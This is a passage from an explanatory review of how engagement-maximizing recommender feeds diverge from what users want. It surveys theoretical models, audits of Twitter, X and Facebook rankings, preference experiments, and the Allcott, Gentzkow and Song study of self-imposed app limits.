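Suppose that one user in a hundred is a devotee of the niche type, and a niche item is worth 99 to her. If the platform offers two popular items, she picks one about 84% of the time and gets a utility of about 1.9. If it replaces one of them with a niche item, she almost always picks that and gets about 99. Her utility rises about fiftyfold, but her probability of clicking can rise only from 84% to 100%. For the other 99 users, the replacement lowers the probability of a click to about 76%, so the platform loses clicks on average. Besbes and colleagues prove that if devotees are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement never offers niche items, even if it puts a lot of weight on future visits.

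They compare this with a mixed policy, which starts by offering one item of each type. If a user passes over the niche item, the platform soon goes back to offering her two popular ones. As the share of devotees shrinks toward zero, the results depend on how much the platform values later visits. If it values only the current one, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises average utility by 29.3%. If it values each visit 99% as much as the one before, the mixed policy lowers engagement by only about 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%, because the platform needs few visits to learn which items each user likes.

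The size of that gain comes mostly from how the model is set up. It assumes that devotees are more enthusiastic the rarer they are, so they add about 1 to the average utility of a visit however few they are. Most users lose slightly from the experiment at the start, and the gain depends on adding their small losses to the devotees' large benefits. When Besbes and colleagues drop the assumption that the platform knows how tastes vary and simulate other distributions, the conflict appears only if people who like niche content are rare enough.

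The mechanism doesn't depend on those numbers. Each choice reveals a preference, as Samuelson's theory requires, because the user takes the best option on offer. But a click doesn't record how much better that option was than the others, and neither does a total of clicks. So even if the second step of the inference from behavior to benefit holds for every click in the log, it doesn't follow that more clicks mean more benefit.

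### Does regret follow the unwanted part?

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, published online in *Management Science* in November 2023, a long session harms the user only if it continues past the point where she was done. The harm is greater if she had something better to do. Other researchers have since produced evidence that bears on the model.

Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people for a week as they used their own social media accounts, and asked them about 1,445 sessions. The gap between the time people felt they had meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as duration did, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. When both were analyzed together, the coefficient for duration fell to 0.18 and the gap remained the stronger predictor. People also regretted sessions more at night and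 after using productivity apps, when they were presumably giving up sleep or work, which corresponds to a higher W in the model.

This is roughly what we would expect if the model were right, but it is a weak test. The participants were mostly undergraduates who already used social media heavily. They reported both the gap and the regret themselves, and regretting a session may make someone remember having meant to keep it short. Ahmed and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 86,402 app sessions, in which a session's length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic it felt. That fits a model in which length can come from either phase, but it would also fit many others.

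*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that the signals platforms collect in bulk disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. The model shows how this could happen even if users act deliberately for most of their lives. In the feed with p = 8/9, eight of every twelve logged items come from the unwanted phase, so an algorithm trained on that log would have twice as many examples of what the user couldn't leave as of what she wanted.

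### A feed that responds to the user

The model assumes that items are independent draws from a fixed pool, so the tenth item is as moreish as the first. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is reasonable if sessions are short compared with the amount of content available. But real feeds put the items with the highest predicted engagement first, and many adjust as the user reacts. A user who watches one quarrel for a long time may be shown another, so her own behavior can raise the feed's moreishness during the session.

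*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose System 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and whose System 1 decides for how long. With one particular distribution of engagement lengths, this reduces to the Kleinberg model. The platform infers what kind of user it is serving from what she accepts and refuses, and tries to maximize engagement. A user who knows her own weakness can therefore refuse tempting items until the platform starts to recommend ones that are better for her.

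A user who refuses the tempting item gives up what it is worth to her. Suppose it is worth 2.7 to her and the better item is worth 3. Shirali shows that if enough other users' behavior favors the tempting item, refusing benefits her only if she looks more than 3/(3 − 2.7), or ten, interactions ahead. A less patient user accepts the tempting item every time, and the platform keeps recommending it. The closer the two items are in value, the more patience a user needs, although she also loses less each time she accepts the tempting one.

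A button for signaling disinterest would help. If she engages with the tempting item for twice as long as with the better one, and pressing the button lowers her utility by 0.1, the required horizon falls from ten interactions to just under six. Pressing the button is a credible sign of which kind of user she is because it lowers her utility.

Shirali's result makes it harder to interpret acceptance as endorsement. Two users with the same considered desires could leave very different logs because one is more patient. His chatbot example is a therapy bot that prolongs conversations by validating the client's feelings, even when this delays progress. The client makes a considered decision to start the conversation, but doesn't decide in the same way how long it lasts. The theory makes two strong assumptions, that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform can work out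 their strategies.

### Users who do not foresee their lapses

The Kleinberg model does not require the user to know p, q or v, but it assumes that she correctly estimates how much an average visit benefits her. Because of this assumption, her expected utility never falls below zero, and she quits as soon as the feed becomes bad for her.

Suppose instead that the true moreishness is 0.9 and she believes it is 0.8. She expects a utility of 4 from each visit and gets −1. Until she learns better, she will keep coming back, and the company can raise moreishness further without losing her, so it does not see the sharp drop in engagement that would have alerted it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a shared video embedded in another app has a similar effect, because the user can start watching without having decided to open the platform.

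Long experiments suggest that real users adjust slowly. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, includes two older Facebook experiments. In one, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer penalties for poor content, such as clickbait. After a month this group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active than other users. In the other, sending only relevant notifications reduced the time people spent at first, but after a year they were spending more time than the comparison group.

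In an experiment published in 2013, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users. These users put more effort into refining their queries to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. This looks like the bicycle example, with more activity and less value per step, and can be explained without assuming a lack of self-control.

In the model, the user leaves as soon as a visit stops being worthwhile. In the experiment, users took months or years to react, so a company that ended it after a few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The delayed decline in activity is better evidence of dissatisfaction than the early rise is of satisfaction, but it is still a measure of behavior. Facebook users who spent more time on the service after a year might have found it more useful or become more attached to it.

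### Past use that changes present wants

Kleinberg and colleagues treat users as unchanging and leave habit formation to future work. Their moreishness is therefore different from addiction in the sense that economists usually model. The best-known account is Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), in which a person's past consumption builds up a stock S that fades over time:

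S_{t+1} = (1 − δ)S_t + C_t

Here C_t is consumption in period t and δ is the share of the stock that fades each period. If half the stock fades each day, someone who watches two hours of videos every night ends up with a stock of 4. If she stops, it falls to 2 after a day and to 1 after two. A higher stock makes further viewing more attractive, which is reinforcement. It can also make her worse off at any given level of viewing, which is tolerance.

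In Becker and Murphy's theory she foresees all this and chooses the plan that is best for her over her lifetime. She has no conflicting selves, and she wants every hour she watches, given her past. Her minutes can still rise while her well-being falls, because the stock makes her need more viewing and enjoy it less. If she began because of a bad year, or knew what she was getting into, the theory implies that her choices were the best available to her at each point, but not that she is better off than if the bad year had never happened.

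Both theories allow for people who suddenly quit. Becker and Murphy explain cold turkey by arguing that strong addictions have unstable levels of use, from which a small change can lead a person to binge or quit. The theories differ more clearly on whether someone would want a commitment device, a limit she places on her own future choices. A rational addict has no use for one because she already expects to follow the best plan. In the Kleinberg model, System 2 would favor a device that ended the session when System 2 chose to stop.

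The two mechanisms can operate together. *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* (2024) notes that recent models of addictive goods, including social media, combine temptation with the effect of past consumption on how much a person gains from consuming more. Researchers often can't tell the two apart from observed behavior. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) cites a 2001 study by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi. They found that smokers look ahead, as Becker and Murphy assumed, but that the same behavior also fits preferences that conflict over time.

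Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, looked for the effect of past consumption in the logs of short-video apps. One of their two datasets has about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers. They estimated how the "utility" of each video depends on how much the user has already watched in that session. Earlier viewing increased utility in both datasets. Utility rose for an average of 6.7 minutes in one and 4.9 in the other, then declined. Data from an online shop showed almost no such pattern.

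The result shows momentum within a session, which counts against the assumption that every item has the same pull. It is much weaker evidence about addiction. Xu and colleagues measure utility by adding the predicted probability of a click to the share of the video the user watched. Watching time therefore appears on both sides of their equation, and their analysis assumes the disputed claim that people get more out of videos they watch for longer. Their stock also starts afresh after an hour's break, so the model can't detect a habit that builds up over months.

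Habit also complicates a finding that seems to favor longer sessions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that users came back sooner after longer sessions than after shorter ones, at each of nine cut-offs between 2 and 38 minutes. Users might return sooner because they were satisfied or because they had a growing habit. Heavy users may also have longer sessions and shorter breaks than light users. The comparison is observational, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

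### Counting only System 2's gains

The formula for utility leaves out whatever System 1 gets from an item. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they take the long-run self's preferences to be the person's actual ones. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* argues that such a criterion has to rest on argument, since no measurement can establish which preferences should count. Whether System 2 is the true self is therefore a philosophical question, and the model's utility figures depend heavily on the answer.

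Suppose the unwanted videos make the user laugh, and each is worth 0.5 to her instead of nothing. At p = 8/9, the eight extra items then leave her 4 worse off instead of 8, and the value of the session rises from 0 to 4. If each was worth more than 1, she would benefit from the unwanted phase even though System 2 had wanted to leave. Heathwood's view that satisfying an appealing craving does some good would support this adjustment. Session length would still not measure benefit unless the extra items were always worth more than what she gave up for them.

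The division of the mind into two systems is also open to doubt. Ahmed and colleagues favor an account in which self-control involves a single calculation that weighs expected reward, effort and the value of the alternatives at that moment. On this account, a person keeps scrolling because the next video is easy and rewarding and the reasons to stop feel distant, not because an impulsive part has taken over. The Kleinberg model could still hold, since its formulas require only that people sometimes continue past the point where, by their own standards, they should have stopped. But p would then depend on what else the person could be doing. Someone who keeps watching a video at a bus stop might stop when a friend sits down next to her, so a platform could not treat moreishness as a fixed property of its content.

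## Studies comparing engagement with what users say they want

In the Kleinberg model, a company can't learn from session lengths alone how much of a session its users wanted, so it has to ask them. Several research teams outside the platforms have asked people which posts they want to see, or which values matter most to them, and compared the answers with the posts that an engagement-based ranking puts at the top.

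### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

Milli and colleagues studied Twitter from 11 to 27 February 2023. They recruited 806 Americans through a website for paid online tasks. All of them said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen and covered the page so the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed, as a chronological feed would have shown.

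The participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and answered the same questions about every tweet. The main question was whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter, and they could answer yes, no or indifferent. They also rated the tweet author's emotions and their own. If they considered a tweet political, they also answered questions about its slant and its hostility to the other side. The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it depends on whom the user follows. Someone who follows angry people will see anger in both feeds, so extra anger in the algorithm's feed has to come from the ranking.

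The table shows the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. A positive number means the algorithm's tweets scored higher.

| Question about each tweet | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want to see tweets like it? | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| How angry is the author? | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| How angry does it make the user? | +0.27 | +0.37 |
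| Is the author hostile to the other political side? | not asked | +0.24 |
| How does the user feel about the other side afterwards? | not asked | −0.17 (worse) |

Users in this study rated the algorithm's feed slightly higher than the chronological one, but rated its political tweets slightly lower. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm's feed would be rated higher than a random chronological tweet about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. Since the algorithm did worse on politics but better overall, it must have either chosen nonpolitical tweets that people liked more or changed the mix of political and nonpolitical tweets.

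The algorithm's advantage in engagement is clearer. Milli and colleagues cite randomized experiments inside Twitter in which people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after the algorithm's tweets than after the chronological ones, but also happier, by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers had expected people to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that a company tests whether its rankings bring users back and that people come back to what makes them feel good.

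The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users in a 2020 national survey. The study covered only a brief period in early 2023, before the company published the ranking formula described earlier and long before its current one. Participants also rated every tweet, including those they would have scrolled past. The researchers checked participants' judgments of tweet authors' emotions and hostility by asking GPT-4, a language model, the same questions, and got similar results.

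The audit compared what people said they wanted with what an algorithm selected, but it did not record the participants' own clicks. An algorithm predicts clicks imperfectly, so people may also have ignored some of the tweets they didn't want. Part of the gap could therefore be prediction error.

### What happens when stated preferences do the ranking

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a different feed. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated, scored each 1, 0 or −1 for yes, indifferent or no, and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This feed necessarily satisfied stated preferences better, since it was built from them, so its other differences from the algorithm's selection are more informative. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

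Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's feelings about the two sides after reading did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Giving people what they say they want could therefore leave them with a calmer feed in which most political tweets come from their own side.

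The small pool may partly explain this. The algorithm had picked about half of the twenty tweets for engagement, and polite tweets from the other side may have been rare among them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets that were not hostile to an out-group (a group the author or reader does not belong to). This version showed people far fewer hostile tweets without increasing their exposure to their own side.

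Earlier research on Facebook had suggested the opposite. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) audited two of its algorithms in the United States and India. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people react to fairly automatically. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

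A research brief on the study, published by the Becker Friedman Institute for Economics at the University of Chicago, also reports that posts people said they wanted to see tended to rank higher in News Feed. But among posts that people said they wanted equally, those by friends of their own race ranked higher. So engagement-based ranking favored the user's own group more than stated preferences did on Facebook, but less on Twitter.

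Milli and colleagues suggest that the kind of group explains the difference. People may show racial or religious bias in quick reactions that they would disown on reflection, but they may prefer their own political side deliberately. Social-desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good, could also explain the difference. A white user may not want to tell a researcher that she would rather skip her Black friends' posts. Few people feel the same embarrassment about skipping politicians from the other party, so a survey would record the political preference and miss the racial one.

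The friend suggestions are some evidence against the second explanation for the Facebook result. If users had a settled preference for their own race and were hiding it when surveyed, it should also appear in whom they befriend, and then in the suggestions. This evidence is not strong, since the two algorithms learn from different data and serve different purposes.

### Posts scored against a person's values

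A newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), asked people about their values instead of about each post. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about each of the 19 types of human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, achievement, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgments then labeled the values expressed by the posts in their feeds.

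The researchers looked at all recent posts by accounts a person followed and worked out which values made a post more likely to reach that person's "For You" feed. They compared this ranking of values with the person's own using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm favored when choosing from those accounts' posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. It tended to promote posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring and dependability.

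| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values users thought it promoted | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The correlations in the first two rows are weak, and the one for Republicans changed sign when the researchers repeated the study, but the difference between the parties appeared both times. Users also underestimated the mismatch, though Democrats perceived a larger mismatch in their feeds than Republicans did in theirs, and it was in fact larger.

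The last three rows suggest a cause. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to their values, and for Democrats the relation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions recorded, yet in Twitter's published weights from 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose that when a user argues with a post she dislikes, the algorithm learns to show her more like it, and she argues again. Democrats may see more such posts because posts expressing Republican values attract more engagement on X overall.

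The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for the reply step is thin. The data on participants' own behavior cover 961 actions by 149 people on a single day, so 6.8% is about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that a causal test is still to come. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the university institute that partly funded the study, says that people react more to posts that go against their views than to posts that suit them. This goes further than the data, in which the great majority of recorded actions were likes and reposts, mainly of posts that matched users' values.

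X may also have changed since. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirming that predicted replies had contributed most to users seeing ragebait, posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. He said X had recently given predicted replies a fifteenfold boost on posts by friends, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Outsiders would need X's data to check that reduction. His account of the cause agrees with the explanation by Epstein and colleagues, and he had access to the system. A reply still counted ten times as much as a like in the weights X released in August 2026.

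People's values also don't always match the posts they want to see. Someone who ranks tradition near the bottom of her list may love posts about restored steam railways, and someone who ranks caring at the top may find posts about caring dull. The direct question that Milli and colleagues asked is therefore better for finding out which posts people want. The advantage of the questionnaire is that it measures something stable that people can report without seeing any posts, so the posts can't sway their answers.

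### Feeds that people arranged for themselves

If engagement is the wrong evidence for algorithms to learn from, one remedy is to let people set the ranking themselves. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried this with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. In an initial survey, participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. Half of the posts came from reliable sources and half from unreliable or strongly partisan ones. Participants gave significantly more coins to the reliable posts but engaged with them no more than with the others.

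This small study can't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one. They wanted to interview people about the gap and regarded its existence as already established. Of the 38 people who got as far as this check, 34 passed, but the check was easy to pass. It required only that a person had engaged with a low-quality post after giving its category one coin or less. Splitting ten coins evenly over eight posts gives 1.25 coins each, so a rating of one coin is barely below average.

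In interviews, the 20 participants then acted as feed designers. Each chose one of three invented users, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, decided what values that user's feed should serve, and arranged 15 posts accordingly. The researchers compared these feeds with random feeds and with a feed that ranked the same posts by how many reactions they had originally received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than the random feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Participants put reliable sources first and said they found their own feeds more satisfying.

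A feed that overlaps with the engagement ranking less than chance would predict is evidence that participants were avoiding what the most popular posts had in common. They described those posts as shocking or made to stir up controversy. But the engagement ranking was based on strangers' reactions to the original posts and wasn't tailored to the invented user. A real platform would personalize its ranking, which might have brought it closer to what participants chose.

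These feeds also mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking did, unlike the one-sided result on Twitter. The study's setup helps explain the difference. The researchers had chosen 15 posts with a balance of viewpoints, 6 of the 20 participants were independents, and everyone was arranging a feed for somebody else. People designing a fair feed for an imaginary teenager have reasons to include both sides that they may not feel when choosing their own reading.

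Other researchers have built tools that re-rank people's real feeds. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes how Kolluri and colleagues used language models to classify posts so that users can re-rank their feeds in real time by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Their tool, presented in *Alexandria* (2025), draws these values from six existing theories. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues point out that the tool doesn't represent which values conflict. They used Schwartz's 19 values instead because his theory describes these conflicts, which matter because promoting some posts in a ranking means demoting others.

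Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their version in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people. They re-ranked each person's own X feed by the values the person had reported in a questionnaire or set with sliders, and showed it next to the original without saying which was which. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Participants correctly picked out the value-ranked feed 72.6% of the time when it used a single value and 61.5% when it used several, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

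So people can recognize their own stated values in a feed, at least roughly, and an engagement ranking orders the same posts very differently. But a user could correctly identify the feed that promotes humility and still choose to read the other one. She might also be worse off with the humility feed, if the posts she had been enjoying were not the ones that expressed her highest ideals.

### An experiment on actual and ideal preferences

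In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment that comes closer to testing whether people benefit. They first asked 898 people to rate how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used these ratings to train one model to predict a new person's actual preferences and another to predict their ideal preferences, both from that person's reactions to other articles. They then randomly assigned 6,488 new participants to get one article recommended by the first model, one recommended by the second, or one selected at random.

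Both models beat the random article on every measure, including how much better off people felt, so serving people's preferences was much better than ignoring them. The researchers then compared the two models using the 2,504 people for whom the models picked different articles. If the three groups were equal in size, the models picked the same article for about 40% of people.

When the two models' recommendations differed, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual model a paternity scandal. Participants could choose the recommended article or have the computer draw one at random from ten. They all read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so that the comparison would include people who had not wanted it. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, except for the choice and the payment.

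| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month, in dollars | 1.84 | 2.19 |

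A company looking only at the first row would choose the actual-preference model, which did worse on every other measure except enjoyment. The differences in "better off" and "best interest" are over half a point, while the difference in willingness to use the service again is under a fifth of a point. People answered after reading a single article, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do after a month.

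The second and third rows support opposite conclusions, and which row counts depends on what makes a life go well. A hedonist would give weight to the half-point of extra enjoyment, and so would Heathwood if the article was more appealing as well as more fun. Someone who thinks considered preferences matter most would favor the ideal model. The researchers treat feeling better off as the measure of being better off, which is a defensible but contestable choice.

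Both models also learned from what people said, since even the "actual" ratings are survey answers, not clicks. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of stated preference, one of which predicts clicks better. This is partly a strength, because people evidently can report that their wants and their ideals differ, but it means the experiment doesn't directly test a system trained on engagement.

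### Switching people between feeds

The studies so far ask people about posts, but a field experiment can change the feed and track the effects over weeks. In one that *Nature* published in February 2026, researchers randomly assigned active users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. The research involved nearly 5,000 people (Nature Asia, *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes*, 2026). *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more and shifted toward conservative positions, while people who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected partisanship or hostility to the other party.

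The result is probably lopsided because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after they went back to a chronological feed. The audit of Twitter treated the chronological feed as the product of users' own choices. Milli and colleagues had warned that algorithms also influence whom people follow, and the experiment suggests that they were right. The audit's baseline may therefore reflect the algorithm's earlier influence, in which case the difference between the two feeds understates its total influence.

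Engagement did not fall among people who lost the algorithmic feed by as much as it rose among people who gained it. If the feed simply served existing preferences better, the two changes should have been about the same size. The difference suggests that what people do in a feed depends partly on which feeds they have had before, which is a problem for treating engagement as a measure of a fixed want.

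These results concern engagement and politics, and they don't show which feed people found more satisfying. A 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, measured political attitudes over up to three months and found that the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties. In interviews for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), most participants preferred the strictly chronological feeds of Mastodon, a network without a central owner. One liked seeing exactly what she had missed, while another wished for an algorithm that would bring the most relevant posts to the top. People who have moved to Mastodon have probably done so partly because they dislike ranked feeds, so we can't assume that users in general share their preference.

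### What a gap can and can't establish

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the weakness that all these studies examine. Designers train a system to predict one thing, such as clicks, and hope it will identify another, such as preferences. A gap between engagement and stated preference shows that engagement misses something people say they value. It doesn't show that anyone clicked compulsively, and none of these studies set out to record failed attempts to stop.

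Provocation seems a better explanation than weak self-control for much of the political gap. On Twitter, the gap appeared only for political tweets, where the algorithm also increased anger the most. On X, the mismatch appeared in replies but not in likes or reposts, as one would expect if people argue with posts they don't want. Someone who replies to correct a false claim may have no trouble with self-control. The studies make this explanation likely but didn't test it. Milli and colleagues didn't record replies, and Epstein and colleagues only observed them. X could test the idea by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users and asking everyone whether they wanted the posts they saw.

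Haste is another explanation, and among these researchers only Agan and colleagues manipulated it. In a lab experiment described in the Becker Friedman Institute's brief, they compared choices people made in a hurry with choices made without time pressure. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices was more biased, even more than the choices themselves. People who choose hastily would often choose differently with more time, but they are not fighting an urge.

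What people say they want can also be inaccurate. If they overstate their interest in serious news, their answers will differ from their clicks even when the clicks reflect what they want. The researchers addressed this problem in different ways, but none fully solved it.

- Kim and colleagues had participants design a feed for an invented person, so that nobody had to defend their own tastes. But this changed the question from what they want to what someone should see, which invites respectable answers. The coin task that established the gap in the first place was about participants' own feeds.
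- Milli and colleagues mixed the tweets from the two feeds, so participants couldn't favor a feed as such. They could still have disowned individual tweets that they secretly enjoyed. The re-ranked feed is some reassurance, because attacks on the other side stayed as common as before. People trying to look fair-minded would have rejected those.
- In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the word "ideally" practically asks for a respectable answer, and so does the question of whether an article left the reader better off. On the other hand, participants admitted to enjoying the less worthy articles more, which someone intent on making a good impression would not have done.
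- Epstein and colleagues could compare stated values with behavior. The values people reported matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked, so they weren't empty talk. Reposts matched best, but people repost in public, where they may also want to look good.

Social desirability bias therefore probably inflates some of these gaps but doesn't create all of them. The political result on Twitter is the hardest to explain this way, since participants who readily endorsed hostile tweets from their own side had little reason to pretend to dislike other tweets.

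Finding no gap between what users click and what they say they want would be no more conclusive. Joel objects to his evenings as a whole, not to any single video, so his answers about each video would agree with his clicks. Researchers who audited the app the way Twitter was audited would conclude that it was giving him what he wanted.

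## Evidence that people use these products more than they want to

A researcher could test whether Joel watches more than he wants to by offering him a cap on tomorrow's viewing and seeing whether he accepts. A rational addict would have no use for the cap, but someone who expects to break his own plans may want it and even pay for it.

### Paying people to cut down, and letting them limit themselves

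*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. The researchers recruited them in March and April 2020, using Facebook and Instagram ads that gave no hint of the research topic, and followed them until late July. Participants installed an app, Phone Dashboard, that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day in total. The researchers call this social media use, although browsers account for 44 of the minutes.

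The researchers randomly chose a quarter of the participants to be paid for cutting their use for 20 days. These participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, or $2.50 for each hour they gave up. The researchers announced the payment three weeks before it began, to see whether people would start cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier.

Separately, they randomly gave 60% of participants a feature for setting daily limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When an app reached its limit, Phone Dashboard closed it. Some participants could then extend their time immediately, others only after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others not at all. Participants earned nothing by setting a limit.

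The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. In the three weeks after it ended, people who had received it still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About 89% of those who had the feature set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit in the final three weeks of the study. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

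These results measure two different things. The payment result shows habit formation, meaning that past use affects how much people want to use the app now. After the payment ended, people no longer lost money by using Instagram, but they still used it less, so something must have changed during the paid weeks. That change need not be bad for the user. People may have lost touch with friends on the app, or learned that they did not miss it.

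The limits reveal self-control problems, which in this study means that people use the apps more in the moment than they would choose to in advance. Participants could have used the apps less without any feature, but by setting limits and paying to keep them, they showed that they didn't expect to cut back on their own.

Participants might have set limits for other reasons, such as to please the researchers or try out a new feature. The surveys also guided them through setting limits and encouraged them to match the limits to their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues expect the feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. But novelty should wear off, and in the last week of the study, six weeks after the final survey, the limits still reduced use by 19 minutes a day. People who set tighter limits were also more likely to have said beforehand that they wanted to cut down.

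The limits participants chose would have cut their total app use by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level if they had kept strictly to them. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people extended their time when they reached a limit. Some were presumably giving in to the urge the limit was meant to block, but others may have had a good reason to continue, such as a friend's message. The log doesn't distinguish these cases, so the 53 minutes probably overstate what people wanted to give up, and the actual reduction may understate it.

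About half of the time that the limits cut from the six kinds of use, 12 minutes a day, went to other apps on the same phone. Someone who replaces Facebook with a game has kept to her limit but may not be spending her time as she wished. The payment did not shift time to other apps, and the researchers could not explain why.

### From 22 measured minutes to 48 modeled ones

The abstract of *Digital Addiction* gives a larger figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate comes from a model that combines the two treatments.

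The model has a stock of past use, s, which works like the one in Becker and Murphy's theory:

s_{t+1} = ρ(s_t + x_t)

Here x_t is use in a three-week period, and ρ is the share of the stock that carries over to the next period. The model adds temptation, γ, which makes people choose in the moment as if each hour of use were worth γ dollars more to them than they thought beforehand.

1. The payment shows how strongly people respond to a price. A price of $2.50 an hour lowered use by 56 minutes a day, so each dollar lowers it by about 22 minutes.
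2. In their first three weeks, the limits lowered use by 24.3 minutes. A price of about $1.09 an hour would have done the same, so that is the estimate of γ.
3. The persistence of the payment's effect shows how habit multiplies this. In the estimates, ρ is 0.299, and each extra minute in the stock raises use by 1.15 minutes. If someone permanently gives up one minute a day, her stock shrinks until she uses another 0.49 minutes less. That further cut removes another 0.24, and so on.

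Added up, the total is

24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of the 153 minutes at the start.

The third step goes beyond what the researchers observed. If habit multiplied the effect of the limits, the reduction should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this tension and suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to prices, or that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded faster than their habits did. The 48 minutes is a projection of the long run, which nobody has measured.

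Other assumptions in the model lower the estimate. For example, it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, although participants could often extend their time. Most of the alternative versions the researchers tried gave larger effects, as did weighting the sample to resemble American adults.

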